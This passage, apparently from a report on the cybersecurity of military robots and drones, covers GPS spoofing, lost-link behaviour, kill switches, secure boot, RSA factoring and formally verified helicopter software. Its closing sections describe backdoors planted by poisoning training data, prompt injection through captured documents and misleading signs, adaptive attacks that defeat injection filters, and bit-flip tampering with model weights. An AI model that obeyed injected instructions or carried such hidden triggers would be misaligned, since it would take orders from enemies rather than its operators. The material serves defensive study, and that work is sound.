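Inertial sensors measure a machine's acceleration and rotation without needing a radio signal, but their errors build up. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration makes the position wrong by ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is off by about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. These sensors can help a robot through a short period of jamming, but they are not enough by themselves for a long mission.

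Drift in the inertial sensors also limits their use as a check on GPS. If the two disagree by 150 metres after one minute, the software should treat the GPS position as suspect. After ten minutes, ordinary drift could explain the same disagreement, so a small falsification might go undetected. A camera that recognises landmarks can correct the drift when the landmarks are visible.

The war in Ukraine has severely tested these defences. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. At the lower rate, gunners would need nearly 12 times as many shells for the same number of hits.

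Russia has also improved its own receivers. Their antennas combine more elements, which helps them reject interference, and ordinary jamming has become largely ineffective against them. Ukrainian forces have therefore turned to spoofing. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This makes false satellite signals less useful against them.

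### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a US stealth drone that had flown from Afghanistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports the account of an unnamed engineer working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists jammed its communications, which put it on autopilot, then used false GPS positions to make it land in Iran as if at its home base. They did not need to break the encryption on its commands, he said.

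US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Specialists in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran could have detected a stealth drone, and pointed out that this one used encrypted GPS. Most thought a mechanical or other failure more likely. The engineer said that a small difference in altitude between the landing site and the home base had caused the damage to the drone's underside, but a rough unplanned landing would also explain it. USIP's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* notes that the United States never confirmed what had happened.

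A malfunction seems the better explanation. Iran's account comes from one anonymous man and depends on several difficult steps working in succession. But US officials did not explain how Iran got the drone intact, so the account may be at least partly true.

Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claims about the RQ-170 drone highly questionable, but mention that some experts have suggested a way around the GPS encryption. If the drone switched to civilian GPS whenever it lost the encrypted military signal, jamming that signal would have been enough to remove the protection. Designers should rule out such a fallback whether or not the RQ-170 had one.

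### What a machine does when contact is lost

An attacker who jams the link can choose when a robot loses contact, and so when it starts its programmed response, though jamming does not let him forge orders. A supplier can also cut off contact, as SpaceX did to Russian users of its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine in February 2026, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Robots have four common responses to lost contact.

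| Response | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | May save the machine | Relies on navigation that an enemy may have falsified |
| Wait | Contact may resume | The machine is an easy target and uses up power |
| Land or stop | Ends the mission | An enemy may capture the machine |
| Continue | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can call it off |

Designers can combine these responses to a lost link. A robot that guards a road near a town could lock its weapon at once, wait five minutes and then drive home using its camera and inertial sensors. An air-defence robot on a ship may need to continue its task, because an attacker would probably jam the link just before firing a missile.

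A machine that loses contact with its operator does not always respond reliably. In June 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone lost control because of Russian electronic warfare and ended up off Romania, according to a navy statement in Ukrinform's *Ukraine confirms naval drone reached Romania due to enemy EWs measures*. *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion* (McGrath and Ghirda, 2026) reports that the drone blew itself up in a Black Sea port without casualties. The Ukrainian navy had warned Romania. Self-destruction can keep a machine out of enemy hands, but it is dangerous when nobody controls where the machine is.

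More autonomy reduces the need for contact between operator and machine. IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) points out that without a link to a pilot, there is nothing to cut or spoof. An operator who steers by hand might send ten commands a second, or 72,000 in two hours, while an autonomous robot might need a single order for the whole mission. Sending fewer commands helps mainly against jamming. It helps less against forgery than these numbers suggest, because a good message authentication code (MAC) makes even 72,000 commands extremely hard to forge.

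Being unable to recall robots is a problem when the order itself is wrongful. Suppose a rogue officer sends 20 robots on a two-hour mission and his commander finds out after ten minutes. If she can recall them at once, they will have been active for a total of 200 robot-minutes, compared with 2,400 if they complete the mission.

The robots could instead stop unless they receive a fresh, authenticated signal to continue every 30 minutes. The commander could then limit the total to 600 by withholding the next signal. But an enemy who jams the signal could stop the whole fleet within half an hour, so the "always/never" dilemma applies here too.

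### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces have mostly chosen to let drones continue when they lose contact with the pilot, but only after a person has picked the target. Kostiuk and colleagues describe small add-on computers that take over from the pilot for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often breaks the radio link. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, give the example of the TFL-1, which can continue alone if it loses contact after a person has chosen the target.

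AI guidance in the last stage of flight has made jamming much less effective. A volunteer who served with a drone team was disillusioned because jamming so often threw standard drones off course. The website Trench Art argued in July 2026 that AI guidance had since largely solved this problem. That may overstate the improvement, because the guidance does not help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach.

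Some drones avoid radio by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the operator. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. But the cable can break, and its length limits the drone's range. For a small drone on a short mission, the cable avoids much of the trade-off between resisting jamming and keeping the ability to recall the drone.

Russia may be going further and removing the operator link altogether. In July 2026 a Ukrainian defence adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, described a Molniya attack drone that had struck a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*). No one can recall a drone by radio if it has no receiver, but one wreck is thin evidence of how many such drones Russia has or how well they choose targets.

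At 30 metres a second, a drone that takes over from its operator for the last 300 metres cannot be recalled for ten seconds. At the same speed, one that flies 30 kilometres without a link cannot be recalled for almost 17 minutes, long enough for a school bus to arrive at the target or for a ceasefire to begin.

An autonomous drone could still carry a small receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. Jamming the receiver would not stop the mission, since the drone would continue unless it received that order. The receiver would add weight, cost and another key to distribute, and a stolen key would let an enemy call off the attack. It is probably worth having on a long flight towards a place where civilians may be present.

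## Protecting the machine against capture and altered software

A secure radio link does little to protect a robot once the enemy has captured it and can work on it directly. Lin and colleagues asked how to stop an enemy from reprogramming a captured robot. They expected that robots would often be captured intact, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before capture.

A robot that tends to hold its fire is less likely to kill civilians by mistake, but it is easier to capture. Better protection for its software and secret keys eases this conflict. If the robot erases its keys when someone opens its case, there is less need for it to shoot at that person.

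### Checking software at start-up

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which the computer checks each piece of software before running it. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the software, called a hash, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the supplier's premises. As with signed orders, the robot stores only the matching public key.

When a maintainer switches on robot 7 in the hypothetical unit, the sequence might run as follows:

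1. The main chip runs a small program that its manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware.
2. This program loads the start-up software, computes its hash and checks the supplier's signature.
3. The start-up software checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the programs that steer the robot and control its weapon, along with stored settings such as the map of approved areas.

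If a check fails, the robot stops or enters a repair mode with its weapon locked. The sequence of checks must begin with something nobody can alter, because a captor who controlled the first program could make it skip all the later checks.

Changing one coordinate on the map changes its hash, so a captor who moves the approved area needs a new signature. But the unit needs new maps for new missions and can't wait for the supplier to sign each one, so it needs its own signing key. Anyone who steals that key can move the approved area on every robot that accepts maps signed with it.

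A signed update goes through the same checks, once before installation and again at every start. The robot should also reject old versions. Last year's software still has a valid signature, and a captor might install it to exploit a flaw that the supplier has since repaired. The chip prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Once version 14 has set the counter to 14, the robot rejects version 13. If version 14 is faulty, the supplier has to reissue the older code as version 15.

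The control station can also check what software a robot is running. It sends a random number, and a protected chip in the robot returns a signed message containing that number and the hashes from the last start-up. The station can detect a replayed old answer because it would contain the wrong number. This check is useful if an enemy alters a robot and leaves it where its owners will find it.

Secure boot checks software only as it loads, so an intruder can still exploit a flaw in genuine software after start-up. It also cannot stop a captor from replacing the computer with his own and using the robot's chassis and gun.

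An enemy with enough time and skill can reprogram a captured robot. Good protection makes this slow and expensive, and it can prevent the enemy from using what they learn against the rest of the fleet.

### Keys that the robot erases

The keys inside a captured robot may be worth more to an enemy than the robot. A protected chip can generate a secret key internally and never release it. The robot's computer passes each message to the chip, which returns only the message authentication code. A captor who controls the computer can use the key for as long as he has the robot, but he can't copy it into another transmitter. The military unit can also tell its stations to stop accepting the key.

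Some protected chips also sit behind a mesh of fine wires, with sensors for light, temperature and voltage. If someone cuts the mesh, a circuit erases the keys. A small battery keeps the circuit working while the robot is off.

A hard knock or a failing battery can set off the sensors by mistake and erase a robot's keys. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of this a year, the unit of 20 would lose the use of one robot about every five years, but an army with 5,000 would lose the use of 50 a year, perhaps during a battle. A careful captor may also be able to avoid the sensors, since laboratories have worked out keys by measuring a chip's power consumption from outside. If each robot has its own key, the captor gets only the key to that robot.

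The Pentagon has had a policy on anti-tamper measures since 1999. Its weapons programmes must identify critical technology and make it harder for an enemy to study. The policy aims to stop enemies from copying the technology, developing countermeasures or altering the system. Most details of the measures are secret.

This approach suits a stealth aircraft better than a cheap armed robot. A robot made from commercial parts may contain no technology worth hiding but still be very dangerous if somebody alters it. The Pentagon's separate rules on autonomous weapons are more useful for such robots because they tie anti-tamper measures to the possible consequences of interference.

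### When a signature key gets old

Signed software is only as trustworthy as the signature method, which may have to stay secure for the 30 years a weapon can remain in service. Many older systems use RSA signatures. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Finding them is easy for 3,233 (53 × 61) but extremely hard for a number with several hundred digits.

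By 2007, researchers had named 1,024-bit RSA keys as the next hurdle, according to Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007). Progress was then slow, and the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stayed at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in 16 days that month. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic then factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

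Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at a time. The speed came from better engineering of a known mathematical method.

The work needed to factor a number N by this method grows roughly in proportion to

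exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula gives a rough idea of how much harder longer keys are:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | about 30 times | about 900 |
| 2,048 bits | about 35 billion times | about 1 trillion |

An organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs could therefore factor a 1,024-bit key in about a month. It could take several times longer because longer keys also need more memory, or less time because the methods are improving. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents found a cheaper way to factor such keys by November, while 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

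Researchers have also forged 1,024-bit signatures without finding the private key, using 1,380 processor core-years over five months. Schneier (2026) points out that the method works only on signatures without the usual formatting (padding), so it threatens badly designed systems far more than ordinary ones.

Factoring is the greater danger to a robot that checks updates with an old RSA key. The public key is not secret, so an enemy could copy it from one captured robot without opening a protected chip. After factoring it once, the enemy could sign altered software that would pass all the start-up checks on every robot that trusts the key. The secret keys used for message authentication codes would not be affected, because they do not depend on factoring.

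Designers can use longer keys. They can also use hash-based signatures, which the NSA recommends for software built into devices. They should also make keys replaceable, because if the factory burns the only public key permanently into the chip, replacing the key may mean replacing the computer. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks attacks on RSA, gives 2030 as NIST's planned date for discouraging RSA and 2035 for disallowing it. A robot that enters service in 2027 and lasts 30 years would be in use until 2057, 22 years after the later date.

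### The kill-switch dilemma

A kill switch is a command or device that disables a machine remotely. It can shut off a stolen robot, but Lin and colleagues note that it also gives the enemy a very attractive target.

Remote locking works on civilian machines. In 2022 Russian troops reportedly took combine harvesters from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the dealer had locked them remotely. But the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and they were reportedly looking for someone who could remove the lock. Whoever captures a military robot could also strip it for parts or try to remove its lock.

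Designs differ in who can stop the robot and whether a thief can prevent it:

| Design | Can it stop a robot whose captor blocks the radio? | How an enemy could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed stop command | No | Steal the signing key and stop robots from a distance |
| Authorisation that expires unless renewed | Yes, when it runs out | Jam the renewals |
| Physical switch on the robot | Only if a friendly soldier can reach it | Walk up and press it |

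A signed stop command stops a robot quickly and at a moment its owners choose, but the captor's easiest defence is to put the robot where no signal can reach it. Expiring authorisation works better against theft, because the robot eventually stops working if its authorisation isn't renewed. The clock has to be inside the protected chip, or the captor could set it back.

The physical switch suits maintainers and soldiers who work next to the robot, since it needs no radio or key, but it is a poor choice for a robot that guards a street alone. It is the best protection if the software has failed, provided that it cuts power to the weapon directly rather than signalling the computer to stop.

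Suppose one key can stop all 20 robots, and losing the use of a robot does as much harm as having an enemy use it. One stolen key then does as much harm as 20 captured robots, so the stop switch is worth having only if it would stop more than 20 captured robots for each time an enemy steals the key. If each robot has its own key, the switch has to stop only more than one captured robot for each stolen key. In practice the two harms differ, and which is worse depends on the task, as with the "always/never" dilemma.

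The switch's effect matters as much as its mechanism. A remote command could lock the weapon but leave the robot able to drive home, so that a false command would do the unit less harm. Erasing keys permanently should require stronger evidence of capture, such as a broken tamper mesh. The hypothetical unit could reasonably combine an authorisation that lasts for one mission, a separate signed stop command for each robot and a physical switch that cuts power to the gun. None of these measures stops a captor who replaces the whole computer.

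### Rebuilding a helicopter's software

A valid signature shows where software came from but not whether it contains flaws. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to remove such flaws. It used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified.

HACMS worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each has a mission computer, which handles communications and the camera, and a flight computer, which keeps it in the air. Professional testers from Draper and AIS made up the red team, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

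Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team hacked a helicopter within an hour, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could. The team exploited configuration and memory problems in components from other companies, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. A quadcopter was even easier to hack, partly because it did not encrypt its communications.

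#### What seL4 guarantees

The new mission software ran on seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. A microkernel does only a kernel's most basic jobs, so it is small enough to prove correct.

seL4 applies the principle of least privilege to software. Each program holds a set of capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a resource in the computer and what the program may do with it. The kernel enforces these limits, so if the camera program has no capability for the flight computer's channel, it can't send anything there.

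*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the main proofs. They show that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows, and that no program can gain more access than the access rules predict. They also show that no program can change data or read another program's data without permission. For some processors, the proofs cover the compiled code that the machine runs, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. The seL4 project has also calculated the longest time each kernel operation can take, which matters on an aircraft that must correct its balance many times a second.

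A proof can cover every possible input to a function, even when there are too many to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

#### From quadcopter to Little Bird

The researchers started with the quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Only one component could pass outside commands to the flight computer, and it first checked that they were authentic.

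Boeing's engineers then did most of the work on the helicopter, whose mission computer ran a single application of 87,000 lines of code. They moved the application onto seL4 inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer). This alone added no security, but it let them split the application into isolated parts. They rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition. Software tools checked the design against rules, such as which ground station may steer the aircraft. For each rule, the tools either proved that it held or gave an example of how it could fail.

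The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had proved correct. The team accepted this because outside messages could reach it only through the mission computer. Protecting the routes to a component can take much less work than rebuilding it.

#### What the red team could not reach

The red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. It had all the source code and design documents, and its members had taken part in design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. When its first attempts failed, it was given full administrator rights inside the camera partition to simulate a successful break-in there. The team could run any program in the partition but could not get out, reach the flight computer or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

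Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes the final demonstration on 9 February 2017, in which the helicopter flew itself with people on board while two attacks were under way. One came from a device plugged into a USB socket during maintenance. The other simulated a malicious supplier, whose camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, and the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

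Red-team hackers took over a conventional quadcopter through its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Hackers at the DEF CON convention tried to break into a rebuilt version and failed.

This is unusually strong evidence, because few real intruders would get the design documents and a partition of their own. But a foreign intelligence service could spend longer than six weeks on an attack. DARPA slightly overstates the result when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. The kernel's isolation had been proved, but the helicopter also contained ordinary networking code, and the argument from the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was partly informal. The red team's report more carefully described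 the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

### What the proofs assume

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. This is reasonable, because engineers can't foresee every legitimate order, but it means that a rogue officer could have crashed the rebuilt helicopter as easily as the original. They also saw no straightforward protection against an attacker who took over an authorised user's identity.

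*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) argues that HACMS did not address how apparently harmless commands could make a drone fail. A command to turn may be correctly formed and come from an authorised sender, yet be dangerous near a cliff. Preventing this requires limits on the drone's behaviour as well as correct software.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the encryption is sound. They do not rule out timing channels, in which one program can extract information about another from how long an operation takes. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) also lists the kernel's start-up as unverified at that time. The program that checks the proofs must also be correct, although its core is small and many people have examined it.

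HACMS did not address jamming, except to require that the aircraft follow its programmed response when it lost contact. Its tests did not cover physical capture either. The red team attacked remotely and later from components on board, whereas a captor could replace the verified software. seL4 can't protect a computer that is no longer running it, so a robot also needs secure boot. seL4 is still useful alongside secure boot because it leaves an intruder fewer flaws to exploit after a valid start.

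### The falling cost of proof

The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and needed some 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Heiser (2020), one of the kernel's designers, put seL4's cost at $400 a line, compared with $1,000 for a commercial high-security kernel and $100 to $150 for an ordinary research kernel.

At $400 a line, proving the helicopter's entire mission software correct would have cost about $35 million, while proving a 10,000-line kernel costs $4 million. The kernel's proof would cost the hypothetical unit $200,000 a robot, but an army with 20,000 robots would pay $200 for each. seL4 is also free to reuse, so a new buyer pays mainly to adapt it and to divide its own software into isolated parts.

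DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Its SafeDocs programme worked on parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use. DARPA estimates that about 80 per cent of the flaws in a large public database involve parsing. Another programme, PROVERS, develops tools that help ordinary engineers design software that is easier to prove correct. The tools also reduce the work of repairing proofs after the code changes, which matters for robots because an update can invalidate a proof that took months to write.

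In 2025 DARPA still listed the need for experts and the steep learning curve as drawbacks of formal verification. AI has since become very good at finding proofs. Eisele mentions that in November 2026 a research version of Claude found a new proof in complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science. Formal verification suits AI particularly well because a separate program checks every step. If an AI model writes a hundred wrong proofs and one correct one, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and the mistakes waste only computing time.

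Heiser's figure of $400 a line is therefore probably far too high for similar work today. The saving is greater on the proof than on the specification, which states what the software should do, because people still have to decide what belongs in the specification. A proof could correctly show that a robot fires only inside the area on its map, even though the specification never required anyone to approve the map.

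AI also makes software that hasn't been formally verified riskier, because the coding agents that adapted factoring software to GPUs in days can help an intruder study a captured robot's code just as quickly. The case for formally verifying software that controls a weapon is therefore much stronger in 2026 than when HACMS ended.

### What commercial robots leave out

Armies can also buy robots made for factories, laboratories and hobbyists, which are cheap and immediately available. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of robot dogs and humanoids, has received the most attention from security researchers, partly because they can afford its products.

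In spring 2025 Andreas Makris and a colleague found a remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that the company had not told buyers about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that the researchers could not say whether it was deliberate or the result of "sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called it intentional and a direct threat to national security. The researchers' caution fits the evidence better, but a hidden remote-access service is dangerous even if the company left it there by mistake.

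In September Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several newer Unitree models that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control. An infected robot could infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the pair had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

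Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, assessed Unitree's G1 humanoid in more detail. The safeguards they found missing correspond closely to the protections described above:

| Missing safeguard | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | A key taken from one robot worked on all the others |
| Checks on data received during wireless set-up | A stranger nearby could run his own software |
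| Closed debugging connectors | Anyone who opened the case had an easier way into the electronics |
| Notice of data sent to the manufacturer | Owners did not know that the robot reported to servers every five minutes |

The shared key is the most serious of these for an army, which must expect an enemy to capture some of its robots. The assessment is also inconsistent, because a table lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software while the text describes such secrets.

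The evidence of spying is also weaker than the headlines suggested. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists sound and images among the data that the G1 sent out. But in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre say that they could not confirm this in their inspection. The messages they recorded contained battery levels, the torque and temperature of each joint, and the state of the robot's programs. Even these data could reveal when a military unit's robot was active.

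Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, scored three other humanoids, Pepper, the G1 and Digit, against 39 known attacks and 35 defences, and the scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. Mayoral-Vilches objects that such frameworks are based on very few real incidents and that taking a robot apart reveals flaws no model would predict. The scores are useful for finding gaps, but a robot that scores 79.5 per cent could still have one flaw that gives an intruder full control.

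Unitree responded better in 2026. Olivier Laflamme found that its cloud service would help any account holder obtain the key of a G1 robot they did not own. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company added an ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Flaws in the robot's software were taking longer to fix. A company can correct its servers for every customer at once, but each robot has to receive and install an update.

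Military use of these machines is still limited. Mayoral-Vilches includes defence among the fields trying out humanoids, for tasks such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that press reports identified as a Go1, the model in which Makris later found the hidden service. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, have tested a Unitree Go2, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them about the Bluetooth flaw.

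Military machines can be insecure too. The original Little Bird withstood attack for less than an hour. DARPA then paid to have its software rebuilt, whereas the buyer of a $20,000 humanoid depends on the manufacturer for such fixes. Owners can turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated network, as Mayoral-Vilches advises. An army that mounts a gun on such a robot should also give the gun a separate controller with its own keys, so that someone who takes control of the robot's legs cannot fire the gun.

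## AI models and their suppliers as ways in

Secure boot can confirm that a robot runs the exact file its supplier signed, but not that the file was sound when the supplier signed it. That is harder for other engineers to check in an AI model than in ordinary software, because a model has almost no code for them to read.

A learned model consists mostly of numbers called weights. When a camera picture arrives, the computer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer of calculations, until the last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "military lorry". During training, a program shows the model millions of examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Engineers don't choose the individual weights and couldn't say what any one of them is for. A robot-control model may have 7 billion weights, and reading them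 at one per second would take over 220 years.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that people may be unable to audit such a model's decisions with high confidence. They also give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. This makes sabotage harder to recognise, because an investigator may not be able to tell whether a model has been tampered with or is failing in conditions it wasn't trained for.

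Formal proof doesn't help much either, because nobody has an exact specification of what a military lorry looks like.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Someone who poisons the training data can influence a robot without touching it. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. The model passes its tests and works normally until the signal appears.

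Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

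The experiment suggests that an attacker can succeed with a roughly fixed number of documents, at least for a simple behaviour like producing gibberish. Many people had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer. The experiment does not establish that the same number would work on a much larger model or on one that recognises vehicles.

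Models that control robots can carry backdoors too. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into models that turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movements. On standard robot-arm tasks, the backdoor worked nearly every time the trigger appeared, while performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. It also survived further training. The researchers controlled the training, so their experiment resembles an attack by a malicious supplier more than one by an outsider who slips a few pictures into somebody else's collection.

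Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, though a careful attacker would choose a rarer one. Testers who try 10,000 pictures have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance.

Scanners that examine the model itself do better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes one for language models that caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is good for a young technique, but the scanner missed about one in eight backdoored models, and 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent. It also needs the model's weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. A model that picks out vehicles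 in camera images is a different kind of program from a language model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a scanner would catch a backdoor in a weapon.

Armies therefore have to protect the data as well as inspect the trained model. A supplier can record where each picture came from, compute its hash on arrival and limit who may add or relabel pictures. The army can keep its own test pictures secret so that nobody can tune a model to pass the test.

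A military buyer can also buy two models trained on separately collected data and compare their answers. If each model misidentifies 2 per cent of vehicles and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 4 per cent. A robot that sees 100 vehicles a day would then refer about four of them to a person, which is a manageable number. If somebody used a backdoor in one model, the two models would disagree at that moment. The comparison would miss a backdoor that entered both models through a shared source, such as a public model or picture collection.

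A separate circuit that keeps the weapon locked outside an approved area also limits what a backdoor can do, though the robot may still choose the wrong target inside that area.

### Instructions hidden in what the model sees

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read in the same stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. If an officer asks it to summarise a captured document that contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow that instruction. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It matters to armies because they are trying out language models in command posts, where some of the documents the models read will come from the enemy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one such model, Defense Llama, among systems demonstrated for command, targeting and combining reports.

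In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the visual version of this attack. They placed signs with misleading wording in view of AI systems that used vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. The signs misled an aerial object-tracking system in up to 95.5 per cent of trials, a driving system in up to 81.8 per cent and a system that chose drone landing sites in up to 68.1 per cent. The signs also worked on a small real vehicle.

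These figures are for the signs that worked best, and a sign on a battlefield may be muddy, distant or facing the wrong way. A model that only sorts vehicles into types cannot follow written instructions. But armies are attracted to vision-language models because they can cope with situations nobody planned for, and that ability comes with the ability to read.

A sign that a robot sees and obeys is, unlike a decoy, close to an order from an unauthorised person. The radio link's message authentication code does not protect against this, because the order arrives through the camera.

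Filters that look for hidden instructions have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks, and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, largely because they had tested against attackers who did not adapt, whereas an army should expect its enemies to adapt.

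Restricting what the model can do is a more dependable defence. Designers can treat all input to the model as evidence, never as orders, and have an ordinary program check each action the model proposes against signed mission limits on area, kinds of target and hours. A deceptive sign could then make a drone pick the worst of three approved landing places, but not an unapproved one. This also makes the drone less flexible, because it cannot use a good landing place that nobody has approved.

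### Stealing or changing the weights

Someone who steals a copy of the model can test it in private for as long as they like, looking for disguises it fails to recognise or wording that makes it follow unauthorised commands. Any weakness they find is present in every robot that runs the same model.

An altered copy would fail the robot's signature check at start-up, but a change made later can escape it. Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated such a change in *GPUHammer*. They disturbed the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor until single bits flipped from 0 to 1 or back. One flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

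A single bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, changing one bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A number that large outweighs everything else the next layer adds up.

The attacker's program had to be already running on the same processor, which is more likely in a shared data centre than on a robot. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and, in the team's tests, slowed the processor by at most about 10 per cent. A robot could also recompute the hash of its weights every few minutes and lock its weapon if the value had changed.

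A captured robot contains its own copy of the model. Encrypting the stored file helps only until the computer decrypts the weights to use them. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer popular in robotics, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions while it ran the model. This takes skill and equipment that an intelligence service has. An army that expects to lose robots should assume that the enemy will eventually have the model too, and avoid any design that is safe only while the model stays secret.

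### RAND's five security levels

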